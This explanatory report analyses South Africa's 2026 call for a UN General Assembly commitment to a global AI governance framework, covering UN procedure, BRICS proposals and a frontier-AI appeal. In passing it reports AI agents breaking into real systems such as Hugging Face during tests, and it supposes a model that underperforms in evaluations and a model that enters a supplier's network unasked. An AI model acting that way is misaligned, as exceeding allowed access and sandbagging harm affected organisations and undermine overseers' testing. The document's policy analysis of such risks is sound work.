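# South Africa's call for a UN General Assembly commitment to a global AI governance framework

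## How the General Assembly makes commitments, and what it had already done on AI

Each of the 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) has one vote in the General Assembly. On 22 September 2026, early in the Assembly's 81st annual session, South Africa's ambassador to the UN said the Assembly should issue a statement committing the international community to develop a framework for governing artificial intelligence (AI) globally. The framework would be an agreed set of international rules, principles or institutions.

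Over two and a half years, the General Assembly had adopted resolutions on AI and set up a panel of scientists and a yearly forum for discussion, but the UN still had no global framework for governing AI. How much the ambassador was asking for depends on what an Assembly commitment can do and how far the earlier resolutions already went.

### What can come out of a session

A "statement" from the Assembly could take several forms. The Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for peace and security, issues formal presidential statements that all its members have to accept, but the Assembly has no standard document of that type.

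| Outcome | Who writes it | Who must agree | What it obliges states to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| National speech | The government that delivers it | Nobody else | Nothing |
| Statement or summary by the Assembly's president | The president and the president's staff | Nobody else | Nothing |
| Joint statement by a group of states | The states in the group | Every state that signs | No legal duty; a political promise by the signatories alone |
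| Negotiated declaration | Diplomats from the whole membership, usually under two ambassadors whom the president appoints | In practice nearly everyone, though a vote is possible | No legal duty; a political promise by the membership |
| Resolution | One or more sponsoring states, then whoever joins the negotiation | A majority of those voting, or no objection if no state asks for a vote | A recommendation to states; an instruction to the UN's own staff and bodies |

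Speeches are the most visible of these and commit governments the least. Leaders and ministers deliver them in the general debate, which opens each session and cannot take decisions or adopt texts. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University.

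A General Assembly declaration is usually attached to a short resolution that the Assembly adopts. Calling the text a declaration makes it politically harder to ignore but does not change its legal force. The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, gives the Assembly power to discuss and to recommend. The Assembly's decisions take direct effect mainly inside the UN, where it sets the budget, appoints people and creates new bodies. It could therefore have the UN secretariat open talks on an AI treaty, but it could not make the United States or China accept the result, because a treaty binds only the states that choose to join it.

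Adoption "without a vote" means that no state asked for a vote. A government may dislike a text, let it through to avoid standing alone, and then explain from the floor which paragraphs it does not accept. A recorded vote shows where each state stood. Excluding abstentions, most questions need a simple majority of the votes cast, and a few important ones, such as the budget, need two thirds.

### From a draft to a resolution

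The General Assembly does most of its detailed work in six main committees, each open to all 193 members. A resolution on AI and economic development would go to the Second Committee. The sponsoring states write a draft and submit it to the secretariat, which translates and numbers it. Other states can co-sponsor it. In the Second Committee, the sponsor is very often the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries.

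Delegates then go through the draft paragraph by paragraph in closed meetings, with one diplomat acting as facilitator. Most of the bargaining happens in these meetings, and much of it is over verbs. For example, delegates can change a paragraph in which the Assembly "decides" to open negotiations so that it only "takes note" of a proposal to open them. If the text would cost the UN money, the secretariat has to tell the committee how much before the committee acts.

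When the talks end, the committee approves the draft without a vote, or by a recorded vote if any state asks for one. A state can also ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph. The approved draft is only a recommendation to the full Assembly, which usually takes it up in December. The same 193 states sit in both bodies, so the outcome seldom changes, though the vote count may. A committee vote on AI in November 2026 comes before the Assembly's final decision.

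Sponsors can also skip the committee and take a draft straight to the full Assembly, as they did with the two resolutions that matter most for AI, those of March 2024 and August 2025.

### The texts of 2024

The United States led the first resolution, 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. The Assembly adopted it on 21 March 2024 without a vote and with more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution covers only civilian uses. The Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law, and encouraged them to develop their own approaches to regulation. On international rules, it only recognised that governance was an evolving area that needed continued discussion, and it set up no body to hold that discussion. China led a second resolution, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which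 the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, also without a vote.

The Global Digital Compact, a negotiated declaration on digital technology, followed on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a longer declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Assembly adopted the package without a vote, which can hide a lot of disagreement. Russia and a few allies had tried to amend it at the last minute, and the Assembly had voted 143 to 7 not to consider their amendment. In the Compact, governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance. They left the design of both to later talks and did not promise to negotiate common rules.

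### Resolution 79/325 and the two bodies it created

Those later talks, which Spain and Costa Rica ran on the Assembly's behalf, took about seven months. The two countries consulted states in January and February 2025 and listed the resulting points in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) before several drafts followed. The third revision, of 24 June, added an explicit limit to non-military AI, according to the monitoring site Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. A fourth revision came out in July, and the Assembly adopted the text without a vote as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

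The United States did not call for a vote that day, although its delegates were present and willing to oppose a text alone. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that they cast the only vote at the same meeting against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

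The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is four pages long. The first body it created is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Each year the Panel writes a summary report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This means it can report that a risk is growing and that existing safeguards do little about it, but cannot tell governments which rule to adopt. The Panel may also publish shorter briefs on single themes, and its co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

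The second body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The General Assembly defined it as a platform to discuss cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions. It set seven topics, among them safe AI systems, human rights, gaps in capacity between countries and open-source software. Each Dialogue lasts up to two days and takes place alongside another UN meeting. Two ambassadors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The resolution does not give the Dialogue power to set standards or issue rules to companies or states.

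### The vote on the Panel's members

On 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Her government had let the resolution creating both pass without comment six months earlier.

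António Guterres, the UN's Secretary-General, had proposed the list of names. He said the Panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing" whatever their technical capacity (AP, 2026). Among the governments that spoke in favour at the meeting, China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Britain asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreement.

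The 117 states in favour voted to appoint a list of people, and 72 of the 193 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated. The closest anyone came to South Africa's later request was a speech by Uruguay, on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, recalling the group's call for "comprehensive international frameworks" that would give developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. Those words were not in the proposal before the Assembly, so the vote is weak evidence of how many states would have supported them.

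### The first Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page counts delegations from 163 countries, so about thirty UN members did not take part. Tammsaar spoke of more than 4,200 registered participants, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, a notice from a civil society project on digital policy, puts the number of participants at more than 3,000. Some of the difference may be people who registered but did not come.

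The Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report there. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. The report did include findings that governments might want to act on, such as that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. Under the Panel's mandate, governments had to decide elsewhere how to respond to such findings.

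At a press conference on the first day of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a reporter from AFP, the French news agency, asked whether the meeting would produce a joint statement. López answered that the co-chairs would write a summary, and that member states would decide on "common understandings" the following year, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, added that governments did not have to wait for a global structure acceptable to all 193 members, and that groups of states could go ahead by themselves, as they had on climate and human rights.

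The co-chairs published their summary on 8 September 2026, two weeks before the South African ambassador spoke. They reported four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN's technology office (ODET) reproduces in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity; wide gaps in computing power, data and skills persist and call for investment; human rights, and children's safety in particular, need attention throughout an AI system's life; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. On the last point, the co-chairs offered the UN as a "convening platform", which is well short of proposing that it make rules.

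The two co-chairs, both ambassadors, produced this summary. States did not negotiate it, and none has to defend it. States also agreed less than the list suggests. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a review of the national statements by three international lawyers on EJIL: Talk!, found no reference to human rights in those of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, whereas the European Union, Australia and Uruguay grounded their approach in human rights law. It found more agreement on access to the technology. A global framework would have to settle the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", on which the co-chairs conceded that views still differed, as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

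### The nearest thing to a negotiation

Paragraph 8 of resolution 79/325 comes close to a mandate to negotiate. It requires the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, to hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. This goes beyond anything the Geneva meeting had to deliver. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) therefore expects the second Dialogue to go further than the first.

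An understanding about priority areas is an agreement on which subjects deserve joint attention. Governments could list child safety and the testing of advanced models without accepting any rule on either. The UN General Assembly also decided that the result would serve as "an input" to the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact and to further discussions. By contrast, the Assembly gave a mandate to negotiate in December 2019, when it created a committee of governments to write a convention on cybercrime. No AI text before September 2026 contained such a mandate, whether for a treaty or for a non-binding set of rules. When the ambassador made his request, the 2027 consultations had nobody to run them. The Assembly's president appointed the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, on 16 October.

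The existing bodies have two further limits as a base for a framework. Their work excludes military AI, so any rules that grew out of them would start with that gap, and their future is undecided. Participants in the meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues observed that the Panel has a three-year remit and that the Global Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution does provide for a Dialogue every year, but it names venues only for 2026 and 2027 and leaves the Assembly to consider at the 2027 review whether both bodies should continue.

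## What South Africa asked for, and the framework it had in mind

Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, South Africa's ambassador to the UN, made the request in an interview with SAnews, the South African government's news agency. The interview appeared on 22 September in *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81* (Molobela, 2026), but *New York abuzz as SA prepares to advance multilateral agenda at UNGA81* (Molobela, 2026) had included the same quotation shortly before midnight on 21 September, South African time. Nkosi therefore spoke before the general debate opened in New York the next morning, and was describing what he hoped the session would produce.

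He said it was "important that a statement should come out of this General Assembly", one "committing the international community" to develop a framework for governing AI worldwide. He counted this among South Africa's "apex priorities", the outcomes that would make the session a success.

The ambassador was stating a national position when he told his own government's news agency, on the eve of the debate, what he wanted. But the interview did not put anything on the Assembly's agenda. Before the Assembly could adopt anything, South Africa or another member would have had to circulate a draft and find governments to back it.

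### The wording of the request

Nkosi did not say which kind of Assembly statement he meant, but he gave a clue elsewhere in the interview, when he discussed South Africa's plan for an international panel on inequality. He wanted governments to endorse a "vision statement" for that panel first, and the Assembly to pass a resolution afterwards. He did not say he had the same sequence in mind for AI, but if he did, the AI statement would be a political first step, and a later resolution would set up the talks or a new body.

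The timing is almost as vague. An Assembly session lasts a year, so "this General Assembly" could mean any time up to September 2027. People also use the phrase for high-level week, when leaders come to New York for the debate and related meetings. The high-level meetings Molobela lists cover rising seas, preparation for pandemics, the right to development and the anniversary of the 2001 Durban conference against racism, but not AI. Governments usually spend months negotiating a declaration for such a meeting, so a commitment on AI within the week was unlikely. Nkosi gave no date for the framework itself.

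The "international community" would make the commitment. In an Assembly text, that means the member states, since companies have no seat or vote. The commitment would affect AI companies only if governments then passed laws or the companies made voluntary commitments.

Under Nkosi's wording, governments would commit to a process, "the development of a framework", which could take very different forms. They could promise to work towards a framework, ask two ambassadors to consult everyone on its contents and report back in a year, or set up a committee to negotiate it by a fixed date, much as they did for the cybercrime convention. A government that disliked the idea could accept the promise and then ignore it, but it would have to either oppose the committee or take part in it.

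He offered no draft text and did not say whether he wanted a treaty or a set of principles. He also did not name an institution to run the framework or a government that would co-sponsor the request. Molobela wrote that South Africa hoped to help shape "the international rules that will govern the technology", but "rules" is the reporter's word. Nkosi spoke of guardrails and a framework, which could be much softer than rules.

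One reason for the gaps may be that South Africa added AI to its priorities late. On 5 August, Ronald Lamola, the minister of international relations, briefed journalists in Pretoria on his goals for the session. SAnews' *South Africa to champion UN reform, multilateralism at General Assembly* (2026) reports his remarks on Security Council reform, the equal application of international law and the choice of the next Secretary-General, but does not mention AI. Less than seven weeks later, the ambassador called AI an apex priority.

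### Why he wanted guardrails

Nkosi argued that AI could have "a devastating impact" unless a framework guided "the operation, the development and the spread of AI". That wording covers the companies that train models, the people who use them and how the technology spreads between countries. It is also broader than the remit of the UN's existing AI bodies, which excludes military uses. Nkosi made no such exclusion, though he may not have considered the question in a brief interview.

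He added that technology companies themselves had called for slower AI development because of "uncontrolled models and some rogue behaviour by AI systems". He named no company or incident, but there had been recent examples. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had also broken into real outside systems during tests.

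The claim about the companies is roughly right but too broad. A Daily Maverick article of 14 September, included in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), reports that several top AI executives had publicly called for a global slow-down. That would require their competitors to slow down too, which no company can arrange alone, so the executives' appeals support the case for an international agreement. They do not show that any company had slowed down, or would accept whatever rules governments wrote. Nkosi cited the companies as evidence of the danger, but he asked for a framework rather than a slow-down.

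### The five elements that Ramaphosa put to BRICS

The best evidence of what South Africa would have put into a framework is a speech that President Cyril Ramaphosa gave in New Delhi on 13 September, eight days before Nkosi's comments appeared. He was speaking at the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He made his proposal to that group, not to the General Assembly, and Nkosi did not refer to it in the published interview. Linking the two is therefore an inference, based on the same government raising the same worry both times about AI systems that people cannot control.

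In his *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth*, Ramaphosa began with developers' own warnings about what their systems might do, from advanced cyber operations and help with biological weapons to mass surveillance and job losses. He agreed with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI companies should face formal external checks, audits and government authority. Aviation, pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and finance already work under such oversight, he said. This is different from asking companies to slow down, since an aircraft maker has to pass inspections however often it brings out a new plane.

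He then proposed that BRICS create "an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI", supported by principles for meaningful human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that grow stronger as capability increases, and investment in "sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies. As quoted in SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), he covered these five elements in two sentences, without explaining how any of them would work, and then moved straight on to a shared telescope network and a vaccine research centre.

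Independent scientific evaluation could mean a group of experts who review research and report on it, as the UN's Scientific Panel already does, or a laboratory that tests individual models. Ramaphosa's comparison with aviation and pharmaceuticals points towards testing, because regulators in those industries examine particular aircraft and drugs. The testers would need access to a model before its release, and to a version without the filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, since a refusal can hide what the model can do. They would also need computing power, specialists who are not paid by the companies, and secure premises, because a good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is itself dangerous to publish. BRICS has no founding treaty and no power to make law, so it could not force a company to cooperate. Each member would have to require developers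 in its own territory to do so.

Principles of human control would have to specify which decisions a person must take and, harder still, what makes that person's control "meaningful". A clerk who approves 500 of a system's recommendations an hour is only nominally in control. The person needs enough information and time to disagree, the authority to do so and a way to stop the system. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, governments have argued about meaningful human control for more than ten years without agreeing on a definition.

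For incident reports to be mandatory, someone has to define a serious incident, set a deadline, receive the reports and punish companies that hide incidents. Aviation is the obvious model, because investigators publish what they learn from a crash and airlines everywhere can then fix the same fault. With AI, part of a report might have to stay confidential because the details could help attackers. The definition would also have to deal with near misses, such as an agent that tries to get out of its test environment and fails.

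For safeguards to rise with capability, governments would agree on thresholds, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack without human help, and on what a company must do once a model crosses one. Some AI companies, including Anthropic, have written policies of this kind for themselves. In a public version, governments would set the thresholds instead of the companies, which is presumably part of what Ramaphosa meant by government authority. It would also depend heavily on the testers, because a model that performed below its ability in the tests would have too few safeguards.

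Sovereign AI capacity means a country's own computing power, data, skills and models, which let it build and check AI without depending on foreign suppliers. This is the expensive element, since it requires data centres, electricity, chips and years of training. Ramaphosa wanted the investment to be "simultaneous" with the rest. The timing matters to developing countries, which might otherwise get rules that freeze their present disadvantage, along with a promise of help later. He gave no sum and did not say who would pay. In the same speech he supported a gradual expansion of the New Development Bank, the lender that the BRICS countries set up, but SAnews does not report that he connected it with AI. This element is also in some tension with the other four, because if more countries have powerful models, there are more places where somebody has to test them, report on them and supervise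 them.

### One model under all five elements

Suppose that a company in a BRICS country finishes training a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. Evaluators from the BRICS mechanism get access to it before release and try it on ten practice networks. It breaks into six, while the company's previous model managed one. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The BRICS members have agreed that any model that breaks into five or more belongs in a stricter class. The company may therefore sell access only to customers whose identity it has checked, and must guard the model file against theft and watch for misuse. A water utility in Durban passes the check and buys access to test its own defences. Under the human-control principles, the model may search for weak points by itself, but a named engineer must approve any step that could interrupt the water supply and can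 also switch the system off.

Three weeks later, the model follows a connection out of the utility's network and into a supplier's computers, though nobody had asked it to. The water keeps running, but entering someone else's system counts as a serious incident, and the company has to report it within three days. The evaluators build a practice network with a similar connection, and the model crosses it in four runs out of ten. They warn the other customers, and the company has to suspend sales until it has fixed the fault.

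The company soon announces that it has done so. By then South Africa has its own computing centre and trained staff, so a team in Pretoria can repeat the test with the software that local utilities use. The team finds that the model still crosses the connection in one run out of ten. Without the centre and its staff, the utility would have had to trust the company's announcement or wait for evaluators abroad who had perhaps never seen the software.

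If the company were in California, BRICS could not make it hand over a model before release or report problems afterwards. South Africa could set legal conditions for selling the model in Durban, but the company might decide that the market was too small to justify complying. Anthropic, the one company whose chief executive Ramaphosa mentioned, is American, and the United States does not belong to BRICS. That is a good reason to want a framework at the UN, where the United States has a seat, even though the Assembly can only recommend one. Nkosi did not make this argument.

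### How much of this was new

South Africa had asked for a global framework before, as a member of BRICS. At their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025, the BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI and stressed its significance in the summit's main declaration (BRICS, 2025). According to ITWeb Africa, they wanted an inclusive, representative framework based on sovereignty, development and ethical responsibility. It would cover only non-military uses. Countries would apply its guidelines through their own law or applicable international frameworks, and would develop compatible technical standards by consensus. That September, the BRICS foreign ministers placed the work under the UN, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). A year later, Nkosi added a call for the Assembly to commit itself to the task during the session.

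South Africa used its 2025 presidency of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, to set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. In a speech published by the South African Presidency, President Ramaphosa presented the task force as a chance to "address the limitations in international AI governance". He ended with a call for "technology with humanity", which Khumalo (2025) reported from the Rio summit in *Call for inclusive multilateralism*.

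The task force's plans focused on help and coordination. Mondli Gungubele, a deputy minister, described them in his remarks to the *3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation*. A facility would advise G20 countries, particularly poorer ones, on AI policy, ethics and regulation. A conference would present AI projects from all 54 African countries and connect them with investors. The task force would also track how the G20's other working groups dealt with AI, so that they used the same language. Gungubele wanted South Africa to leave behind "durable frameworks, not just declarations", but he did not propose that anyone test models or report incidents.

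At the African conference at the end of September 2025, the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, welcomed the "AI for Africa" initiative as support for the African Union's AI strategy and its rules on data and digital trade. These development concerns continue in the last of Ramaphosa's five elements, sovereign capacity. Independent testing, incident reports and safeguards tied to capability have no clear counterpart in the 2025 plans and reflect a newer worry about what the most capable models might do.

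### Whether South Africa pressed the idea further

The BRICS leaders adopted their New Delhi Declaration at the same summit, and SAnews mentioned its release in its article on Ramaphosa's proposal. Officials normally settle a summit declaration before the leaders finish speaking, so an idea first raised in his speech would probably have come too late to be included, though South African negotiators could have raised it earlier. Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) and SAnews both presented the mechanism as South Africa's idea, and neither reported that the other members had accepted it. Nkosi would also have had strong reason to mention the mechanism if China, India and Brazil had just agreed to build it. This suggests that BRICS had not taken up the proposal, but the evidence is indirect, because short news reports leave out most of a summit declaration.

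Lamola spoke for South Africa in the general debate on 24 September. SAnews' *Inequality threatens promise of development and democracy* (2026) reports that he called for stronger African participation in shaping the governance of AI. He linked this to critical minerals, saying Africa has the world's largest reserves of them. He argued that Africa should process these minerals where it mines them, and that its young people were ready to take part in that work and in AI research. In both industries, he wanted Africans to share in the skilled, profitable work rather than only supply raw materials.

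Other coverage is largely similar. The Spanish news agency EFE paired minerals with AI rules in the headline of its report in ABC Color, *Sudáfrica reclama para África un papel en la gestión de minerales críticos* (2026). Channel Africa's round-up of the week, *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance*, summarises South Africa's position as a call for African participation. SAnews' *UN reform critical to restoring trust in multilateralism* (2026), a second report on the speech, covers the Security Council, Gaza and nuclear disarmament but not AI.

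None of these reports mentions Lamola asking the Assembly for a statement or a commitment on AI. Journalists may have left it out, but he probably did not repeat Nkosi's request. SAnews had put that request in a headline only three days before it reported the minister's speech, so it had good reason to notice if he made it again.

A role for Africa in writing the rules is compatible with what Nkosi wanted, but it is a different request. Governments could grant it by giving African experts more seats on existing bodies, without starting work on a framework. Lamola's reported emphasis was also closer to South Africa's 2025 position than to the list of safeguards Ramaphosa had read out eleven days earlier.

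### A proposal that South Africa had prepared

In the same week South Africa was also campaigning for an International Panel on Inequality, and it went about this quite differently.

| | Global AI framework | International Panel on Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Partner governments | Nkosi named none | Brazil, Norway and Spain |
| Event in high-level week | Nkosi named none | A meeting of more than two hours on 23 September |
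| First text | A "statement" of unspecified type | A vision statement for governments to endorse |
| Next step | Nkosi gave none | A General Assembly resolution to establish the panel |
| Task | To guide how people develop, use and spread AI | To assess research, monitor trends and examine policies |
| Lamola's speech | No request for a commitment in the press reports | A direct appeal to the Assembly for support |

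The proposal for an inequality panel followed a year of work. During its G20 presidency, South Africa commissioned a report on global inequality, which recommended a permanent international body to monitor it. The economist Joseph Stiglitz joined the four governments in presenting the idea in New York. The United Nations' *Addressing the Global Inequality Crisis* (2026) describes a panel that would gather and assess the best knowledge on inequality from around the world. In his message to the *UNGA81 International Panel on Inequality High-Level Event*, Ramaphosa said it was time to win the Assembly's backing for a resolution. Nkosi had told SAnews that endorsement of the vision statement alone would be "a big achievement for South Africa".

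So South Africa's diplomats knew how to take an idea to the Assembly and had chosen to put most of their effort into the inequality panel. Nkosi called both inequality and AI apex priorities, but he described the next steps and how he would recognise success only for inequality. The inequality panel is also easier to ask for, because its experts would study a problem and write reports, and no government would have to change a law as a result. The Assembly had already created a panel of that kind for AI in 2025. A framework is the harder next step, because governments would have to agree on what to do about the experts' findings.

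## Governments that wanted common international rules, and whether they backed South Africa

In September 2026 several governments asked for common international rules on AI, and South Africa's president signed one of their appeals. None of them appears to have endorsed Nkosi's request for a statement from the General Assembly, and Molobela named no government that supported it. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reviews speeches from high-level week and lists the initiatives that came out of it, but does not mention a proposal for an Assembly statement among them. For South Africa's position, it quotes Lamola, who said that "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules".

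The most likely supporters were the groups South Africa belongs to: the African Group, through which the UN's 54 African members coordinate their positions; the African Union, the continent's main political organisation; the Group of 77 and China; and BRICS. Neither article mentions an endorsement by any of them. These groups also make statements in committee meetings, which few journalists follow, so one of them may have expressed support without press coverage.

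Their silence is weak evidence that they opposed the idea. A group's chair can state only positions that its members have cleared, which often takes weeks, and Nkosi's remarks came out hours before the debate opened. Governments also could not show support by co-sponsoring a draft, because he had not offered one.

The BRICS foreign ministers asked for global rules in September 2025, and the Group of 77 and China did so in a February 2026 speech. SAnews reported that the ministers also wanted national policies and sovereignty taken into account. Both statements came before South Africa's request, so neither can be an endorsement of it. South Africa belonged to both groups at the time, so their positions are not entirely independent of its own.

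Among the BRICS leaders, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, came fairly close to South Africa's position. He told the Assembly that it would be an "unforgivable historical omission" not to regulate AI and big technology companies, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also complained that a handful of companies were bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. Brazil was already working with South Africa on the inequality panel, so it would have been easy for South Africa to ask for its help. But in his reported remarks, Lula did not propose a form for the regulation or mention a commitment by the Assembly.

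### The count of speeches

The Center on International Cooperation cites a UN count of 128 speeches on AI out of 194 in the general debate. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), an article from the UN's news service reprinted by Global Issues, counts 135 leaders who spoke about AI during high-level week, up from three in 2017. The higher number may include speeches at other meetings that week.

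Neither number measures support for a global framework, because a speaker who mentioned AI counts whatever he or she wanted done about it. The 128 include the presidents of the United States and Argentina, who both argued against global controls. They also include Lee Jae Myung of South Korea, who proposed a global hub to spread the benefits of AI, and Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh, who asked for technology transfer and affordable access. Governments could do what Lee and Rahman wanted without agreeing on any common rules.

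The count includes Lamola's speech, although he apparently did not repeat his ambassador's request. About two thirds of the speakers mentioned AI, but it is unknown how many of them would have voted for a commitment.

### The appeal that South Africa signed

Finland and Norway launched an appeal about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) on 21 September, a few hours before SAnews published Nkosi's words. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the text and lists the 22 leaders who had signed by then, including Ramaphosa.

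The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, since both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. Eleven of the countries are European. Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries, and South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were the only BRICS members. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the Dutch government published the appeal a day later with leaders from 21 countries. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

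Those absences matter because most developers of frontier models are American or Chinese. But absence does not reliably show what a government thought. President Emmanuel Macron of France, for example, told the Assembly that countries should be able to audit AI models themselves instead of relying on a few private companies, which is close to what the signatories wanted.

The signatories pointed to AI systems that had got round the safeguards in tests and broken into real computer systems. They also cited a warning from scientists and executives that "the pace of development could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks". They wanted mandatory testing by companies before models were released, and enough access for qualified independent evaluators to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations would coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure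 that every region could get trusted evaluation. UN members would build on what already existed and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help states verify that others followed them, and convene governments when a model crossed a capability threshold.

The appeal is a joint statement, so it creates no legal duty. It demands mandatory testing from companies, but only governments can make testing mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to pass the necessary laws. They promised only to "explore" the institution, which a government could do with very little action. Even if the institution were created, its listed powers go no further than convening states, so it could not by itself block the release of a dangerous model.

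The appeal includes, in some form, most of what Ramaphosa had proposed to BRICS eight days earlier. It differs most on sovereign AI capacity. He wanted investment so that developing economies would have their own, while the appeal offers them access to expertise and evaluation. He had also wanted reporting of serious incidents to be mandatory, while the signatories asked only for it to be "shared". Still, his signature is good evidence that independent evaluation and stronger oversight were general South African policy rather than proposals he had devised for one BRICS summit.

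The other signatories supported a Finnish and Norwegian text that Ramaphosa also supported, but that did not amount to supporting Nkosi's request. They agreed to explore an institution and did not ask for an Assembly statement, whereas Nkosi wanted the Assembly's whole membership to commit to developing a framework. A government could still have backed his request without contradicting anything it had just signed. The list of signatories was the obvious place for South African diplomats to start looking for co-sponsors, but Nkosi did not mention the list in the published interview.

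### A treaty: Türkiye and Singapore

Türkiye was one of two governments on that list that went further than the appeal. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan told the Assembly on 22 September that "it is long overdue now to establish a common international legal framework for AI". Jahangir and Hendrix report that he urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on the subject.

A convention is a treaty. A committee of governments would draft it, as with the cybercrime convention, and each government would then decide whether to sign and ratify it, usually with its parliament's approval. The treaty would take effect once an agreed number of governments had ratified it.

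This is slow, but it produces law. A government that ratifies a duty to test models has to write it into its own legislation, and other parties can hold the government to that duty. A political declaration gives them much weaker grounds for doing so. Erdoğan therefore settled the legal form, which Nkosi had left open. He was no more specific than Nkosi about the content, at least in the words that Jahangir and Hendrix quote.

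Even governments that signed the same appeal would find it hard to agree on what a treaty should contain. Türkiye had left human rights out of its statement at the Global Dialogue in July, while Australia and the European Union had included them. Governments would have to decide, for example, whether a state may use AI to watch its own citizens. The appeal contains only one line about international law, which leaves such questions open.

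According to Channel Africa, Singapore proposed closer cooperation that could include an international institution dedicated to AI and a UN framework convention, which is a less demanding type of treaty. Under such a convention, states accept general duties, set up a body in which they keep meeting, and leave the detailed rules to later agreements. Governments took this approach to climate change, agreeing a general convention in 1992 and then negotiating the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement under it.

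A framework convention can be easier to keep current than a treaty that fixes every detail. A capability threshold set by treaty in 2027 could be out of date before enough parliaments had ratified it. Under a framework convention, states could promise in the treaty to test powerful models, and a technical committee could revise the definition of "powerful" every year. The disadvantage is that a state can join the convention, attend all its meetings and still refuse every detailed agreement that follows.

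Singapore's idea is the closest to what Nkosi described, since "the development of a framework" can naturally be read as a call for a framework convention. It also includes an institution, which his request did not. But Singapore presented the convention only as a possibility, and Channel Africa does not connect the proposal with South Africa's.

### The Secretary-General's risk-management framework

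António Guterres used words very like Nkosi's on the first day of the debate, when he called for work towards a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework backed by independent oversight, Global Times reports. There is no reason to think he was answering South Africa, because he had named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats" days before the session opened, according to the Center on International Cooperation. As Secretary-General, he has no vote and cannot sponsor a resolution, so his support helps an idea only if governments take it up.

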